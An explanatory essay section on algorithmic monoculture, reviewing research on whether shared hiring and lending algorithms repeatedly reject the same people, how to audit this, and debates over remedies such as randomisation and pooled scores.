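In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) focus on the applicants. They first concede that an employer who rejects a good applicant for a silly reason usually does not wrong her. A manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is running the business badly, but has no duty to applicants to run it well. Rejecting someone because of her race or breaking a promise about what the job requires is wrong for other reasons.

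An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another, whose manager has different quirks, but a shared algorithm may take that option away. Suppose the few Williams College graduates in a training dataset happened to be poor employees, and a model learned to reject anyone who went there. If most employers use that model, or others trained on the same data, a good applicant from Williams may struggle to find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale limits a person's life so much that it needs a justification. It has none if the rule doesn't help employers find good staff, and even that benefit may not be enough to justify it.

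Standard fairness tests can miss this harm. A model could select every racial group at the same rate and still reject the same people at one employer after another. Auditors who search for badly treated subgroups usually ignore very small ones, but Creel and Hellman are concerned even when a model persistently misjudges only one person.

In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) propose an alternative: a society where no set of algorithms severely limits people's access to opportunity. They draw on Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach other opportunities. They give the example of an imaginary society that reserves everything worth having for its warriors and selects them by a single contest at age 16. Even if every child had the same training and the contest were perfectly fair, a child with a gift for writing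 would have no way to succeed.

Jain and colleagues define a bottleneck's legitimacy as how well its purpose justifies it, and its severity as how strict it is and how many people and opportunities it affects. Most audits of hiring tools assess legitimacy, because they test whether the tool is accurate and treats groups alike. To judge severity, an auditor would have to know how many other employers use the same tool.

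Creel and Hellman favour breaking up dominant vendors but doubt this would be enough, because rival vendors may train on the same data. They therefore recommend adding some randomness. Several models are often about equally accurate but make different mistakes, so one might overlook Alice, a well-qualified applicant, while another overlooks Juan. If five employers each chose between those two models at random for every decision, the chance that all five would use the one that overlooks Alice would be about 3%.

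This remedy works only if models trained on the available data make different mistakes. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two kinds of mistakes. Some come from random choices during training, so retraining on the same data can produce models that fail different people. Others come from gaps in the data. Suppose one in 1,000 people is well qualified but has an unusual career, and the vendors share a dataset of 1,000 people. There is a 37% chance that the dataset includes no such person, in which case every model may reject people like this, however many times the vendors retrain. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a dataset of about 4,600 people.

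### How often systems fail the same people

Bommasani and colleagues, who devised the homogenisation ratio, tested in 2022 whether shared training data makes models fail the same people. Using a US census survey of 3.6 million people, they built three models to predict whether each person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained the models either all on the same people or each on a different sample of the population. The error rates were nearly identical either way, but models with shared data generally failed the same individuals more often. Experiments on 1,000 German credit records gave similar results. The effect did not appear in every comparison, and it weakened as the samples grew.

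Sharing a model had less predictable results. Bommasani and colleagues adapted CLIP, a general-purpose image model, to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models built on CLIP failed on the same photographs less often than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that CLIP's much larger training data kept the models from learning the quirks of the celebrity photographs. An auditor therefore can't assume that companies with the same underlying model will reject the same people.

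Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined commercial products from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The products recognised emotions in faces, identified spoken words, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. The study covered eleven datasets, with three competing products for each. In all eleven, the three products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Three of the datasets show how large the difference could be:

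| Dataset | Error rates of the three products | All three wrong, if errors were independent | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (emotions in faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| DIGIT (spoken digits) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| WAIMAI (positive or negative text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Updates to the products did little for the people whom all of them failed. Cases that the other two products also got wrong made up 27% of the errors an updated product could have corrected, but only 10% of those it did correct. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's product corrected its errors on 78 WAIMAI texts that all three products had got wrong, but it made new errors on 78 others that its competitors were already getting wrong. The number of texts that all three got wrong therefore did not change, although a yearly audit of Amazon's product alone would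 have recorded an improvement.

Products may fail together just because some cases are hard. Toups and colleagues explored this with 656 photographs of skin conditions, which two AI models and two dermatologists had classified as cancerous or harmless. The dermatologists shared mistakes even more often than the models did. On the photographs that both dermatologists got right, the models' errors overlapped almost exactly as much as independent errors would. This suggests difficulty explains much of the overlap, at least for skin conditions.

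Difficulty does not explain all of the shared failures. All three products sometimes misread faces whose expressions were obvious to human viewers. In photographs of the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than they would have if their failures were independent, but for the lightest skin they did so 1.5 points less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference of this kind. Toups and colleagues could not test whether shared components caused the failures, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their products.

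### Following applicants from one employer to another

The best evidence from real decisions comes from pymetrics, a vendor that had job applicants play online games and used the results to advise employers whom to consider. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the vendor's records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Each applicant had a single ID, so the researchers could follow the same person across employers.

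Of the people who applied for ten positions, pymetrics recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. On average, it recommended rejection for 41.8% of applications. If the recommendations for each position had been independent and had that same rejection rate, about one person in 6,000 would have had ten rejections, rather than one in 25. This rough calculation exaggerates the difference somewhat, because some positions were harder to get than others. Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so rejection by one company guaranteed rejection by any other that used the same model.

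Bommasani and colleagues also ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, including those for jobs the person had not applied for. Each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least one model. But to have a 99.9% chance of getting a recommendation, applicants would have had to apply for 25 positions, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent.

For comparison, the researchers used data from Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 large companies. Applicants in that experiment were rejected everywhere at very close to the rate that independent decisions would produce. This suggests that the pattern at pymetrics is not an ordinary feature of hiring. However, Kline and colleagues invented their applicants, who probably differed less from one another than real applicants do, so careful employers might agree more often about real people.

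Pooling the pymetrics data hid disparities that a separate audit of each position would have found. Across all applications, the selection rate was 52.5% for black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% of positions showed adverse impact against black applicants, and more than a quarter of black applicants' applications went to those positions. An audit across organisations therefore has to keep the separate results as well as combine them.

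Language models may make employers' hiring decisions more alike than pymetrics did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that used these models to screen résumés. Somewhat more applicants got no interviews when all the firms used one company's models, or all used the latest models, than when firms picked models at random. The measure did not account for whether the rejected applicants suited the jobs.

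Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, had ten language models choose between pairs of invented applicants in 76 occupations. They tested each model before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave as intended. The share of applicants whom the models consistently passed over rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Much of this rise was a good sign, because post-training made the models better at recognising whose skills fitted the job, and more accurate models agree more often. The test also required the models to reject one applicant in every pair.

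However, eight of the ten models became less likely to choose older applicants after post-training. Exclusion rates then ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across combinations of race, sex and age, with age accounting for most of the variation. An audit of one of these models could detect its bias against older people, but would not reveal whether the next employer's model has the same bias. If it does, an older applicant who has already lost one job to that bias is much worse off.

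### If the number of jobs is fixed

Manish Raghavan, who helped prove the 2021 result, has since defended monoculture against many of its critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without one however employers choose. An applicant rejected by one firm may also still be hired by the next, even if both use the same ranking, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up is at the top of the list.

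They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Firm 1 chooses first. Suppose nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely.

One shared algorithm can rank A, B and C in six ways. C goes without a job only if it ranks C last, which happens in two of the six rankings (A-B-C and B-A-C).

With a separate algorithm for each firm, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C can miss out in two ways:

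- Firm 1 ranks A first, which happens in two of its six rankings, and firm 2 ranks B above C, which happens in three of its six. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first, and firm 2 ranks A above C. That makes another 6 pairs.

C therefore goes without a job in 12 of 36 pairs, the same one-third chance as with a shared algorithm.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that one shared algorithm is not necessarily more likely than ninety different ones to shut out a whole racial group, because people can miss out without any algorithm ranking them last. If all ninety firms rank someone second and each has a different favourite, that person gets no job. If every available algorithm were extremely biased against some group, a shared one would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm had such a bias, a shared one could never exclude a whole group, but a mixture still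 might by accident. An auditor could also find and correct discrimination more easily with a single algorithm, because it would directly determine who got hired.

Variety among algorithms also doesn't guarantee that people take turns being unemployed. Suppose firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and firm 2 ranks them C-B-A, so each hires its first choice and B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B again gets no job. Hedden and Raghavan add that any decent shared algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work. That helps the Williams graduate less, because she cannot change where she studied and may never get the recent work that would improve her score.

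The pymetrics software recommended everyone who scored above a set mark, so different algorithms could have given more of the 4% a chance with a human recruiter. But because the number of jobs was fixed, each extra person hired would have taken a job from someone else. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that consideration by a human is worth much to someone who doesn't get the job, though they accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement. Their argument shows that counting rejections doesn't measure unemployment, but not that a shared algorithm rejects the right people.

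### Where nothing fixes the number

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that their argument fails if every organisation accepts anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. Different algorithms would then lead to more acceptances in total. But they think lending is roughly like hiring, because lenders have limited funds and a homeowner usually takes out only one mortgage.

This is plausible when money is scarce. If the three lenders in the earlier example had funds for exactly 90,000 loans between them, 10,000 of the 100,000 applicants would get no loan, whatever algorithms the lenders used. But a lender might approve everyone whose estimated risk of default is low enough, and raise more money if many people qualify. In that case, 10,000 people get no loan if the lenders share an algorithm, and only about 100 if their decisions are independent. The other 9,900 get loans without taking them from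 anyone.

Some of those extra loans would go to people who can't repay them, because three independent lenders give every applicant three chances to pass an imperfect test. So the harm of a shared algorithm depends on how many of the 9,900 would have repaid, which we can't tell from the rejection figures.

The argument from a fixed number is weakest where one person's success takes nothing away from others. For example, a speech recogniser can be improved for one accent without anyone else losing access to it. Missed diagnoses and the failures that Toups and colleagues measured are also of this kind. Hedden and Raghavan focus on hiring and similar cases and leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

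### Lost information and untried candidates

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the charge that shared algorithms lead to worse decisions. When many firms assess people separately, they collectively have more information than one algorithm of the same quality, as in the example of the outstanding applicant. Hedden and Raghavan think this advantage is smaller in practice than in the models, because recruiters share prejudices and algorithms share data. A firm can also profit by looking for good people whom the shared algorithm overlooks, so it has a reason not to rely on that algorithm alone.

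The objection they find perhaps most compelling is that an algorithm learns about people mainly from those it selects. If a hiring platform shows a good candidate to a few recruiters who happen to scroll past, it may stop showing her to anyone and never get the data that would correct the mistake. Separate systems are less likely to all make that mistake. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms that started with separate information chose better people over time, and produced better evidence about who the best candidates were, than firms that shared one equally good source.

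Hedden and Raghavan propose combining the separate algorithms into one, for example by averaging their scores. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared such an average hired the best people. Firms with separate estimates did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary estimate did worse. In the simulations of repeated hiring, pooling everyone's information also led to better choices than keeping it separate.

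They admit that combining assessments may not be practical. One firm might use a personality test and another might read candidates' social media, and a central vendor would have to collect both for every candidate. If the assessments came from human managers, the vendor would have to ask all of them about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm. A combined score also does not help someone it underrates, because that person would still be refused by every lender if they all applied the score with the same threshold.

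### Auditing across organisations

To measure homogenisation, auditors would need at least black-box access to every system involved, or each organisation's records of whom it accepted. The pymetrics researchers got both from one company. Their agreement barred pymetrics from editing, restricting or vetoing their work, though they had to keep some company information secret and their access ended in December 2025. To study a whole market, they would have needed similar terms from every vendor in it.

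Linking each person's outcomes was easy within pymetrics, but rival vendors have no common applicant ID. A regulator could require vendors to send their decisions to a trusted body, which would replace names with codes, match the records and publish only totals. That body would have to guard the matched file closely, because lenders who could see who had been refused elsewhere might refuse the same people for that reason, adding to the repeated refusals the audit was meant to measure.

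Even a well-measured result would have to be judged against a standard, and none of the audit laws described earlier limits how often different systems may reject the same person. A high homogenisation ratio does not prove wrongdoing, but a regulator could treat it as a reason to investigate, much as US agencies use the four-fifths rule.

Someone would also have to be responsible for acting on the result. A regulator could hold a vendor that supplies many employers responsible, because the vendor has the data and can change its models. But when several vendors' models agree because they learned from the same public data, no single company has all the data or can change all the models. Toups and colleagues want regulators to provide some form of redress for people whom every system fails. This might be a right to human review, paid for by the whole industry.

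### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Hedden and Raghavan call for natural experiments, in which a market moves towards or away from a shared algorithm for reasons unrelated to its applicants. For example, employers in some cities might adopt a common vendor several years before similar employers elsewhere. Researchers would need to count job-seekers' rejections and follow them until they found work. If a fixed number of jobs determines how many people find work, total unemployment should hardly change. If the critics are also right that the same people lose out repeatedly, more of the unemployed should be out of work for over a year. In lending, researchers could check directly whether more people ended up with no loan.

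None of this would establish whether the excluded people should have been approved. To find out, lenders could approve a small random sample of the applicants they would all normally reject. Suppose 5% of ordinary borrowers default. If 30% of the sample did, the lenders' agreement would mostly reflect a real risk. If only 6% did, the algorithms would be making the same mistake, and thousands of people would be going without credit for no good reason. The lenders could split the losses, and they would also gain information about a group of borrowers none of them had lent to before.
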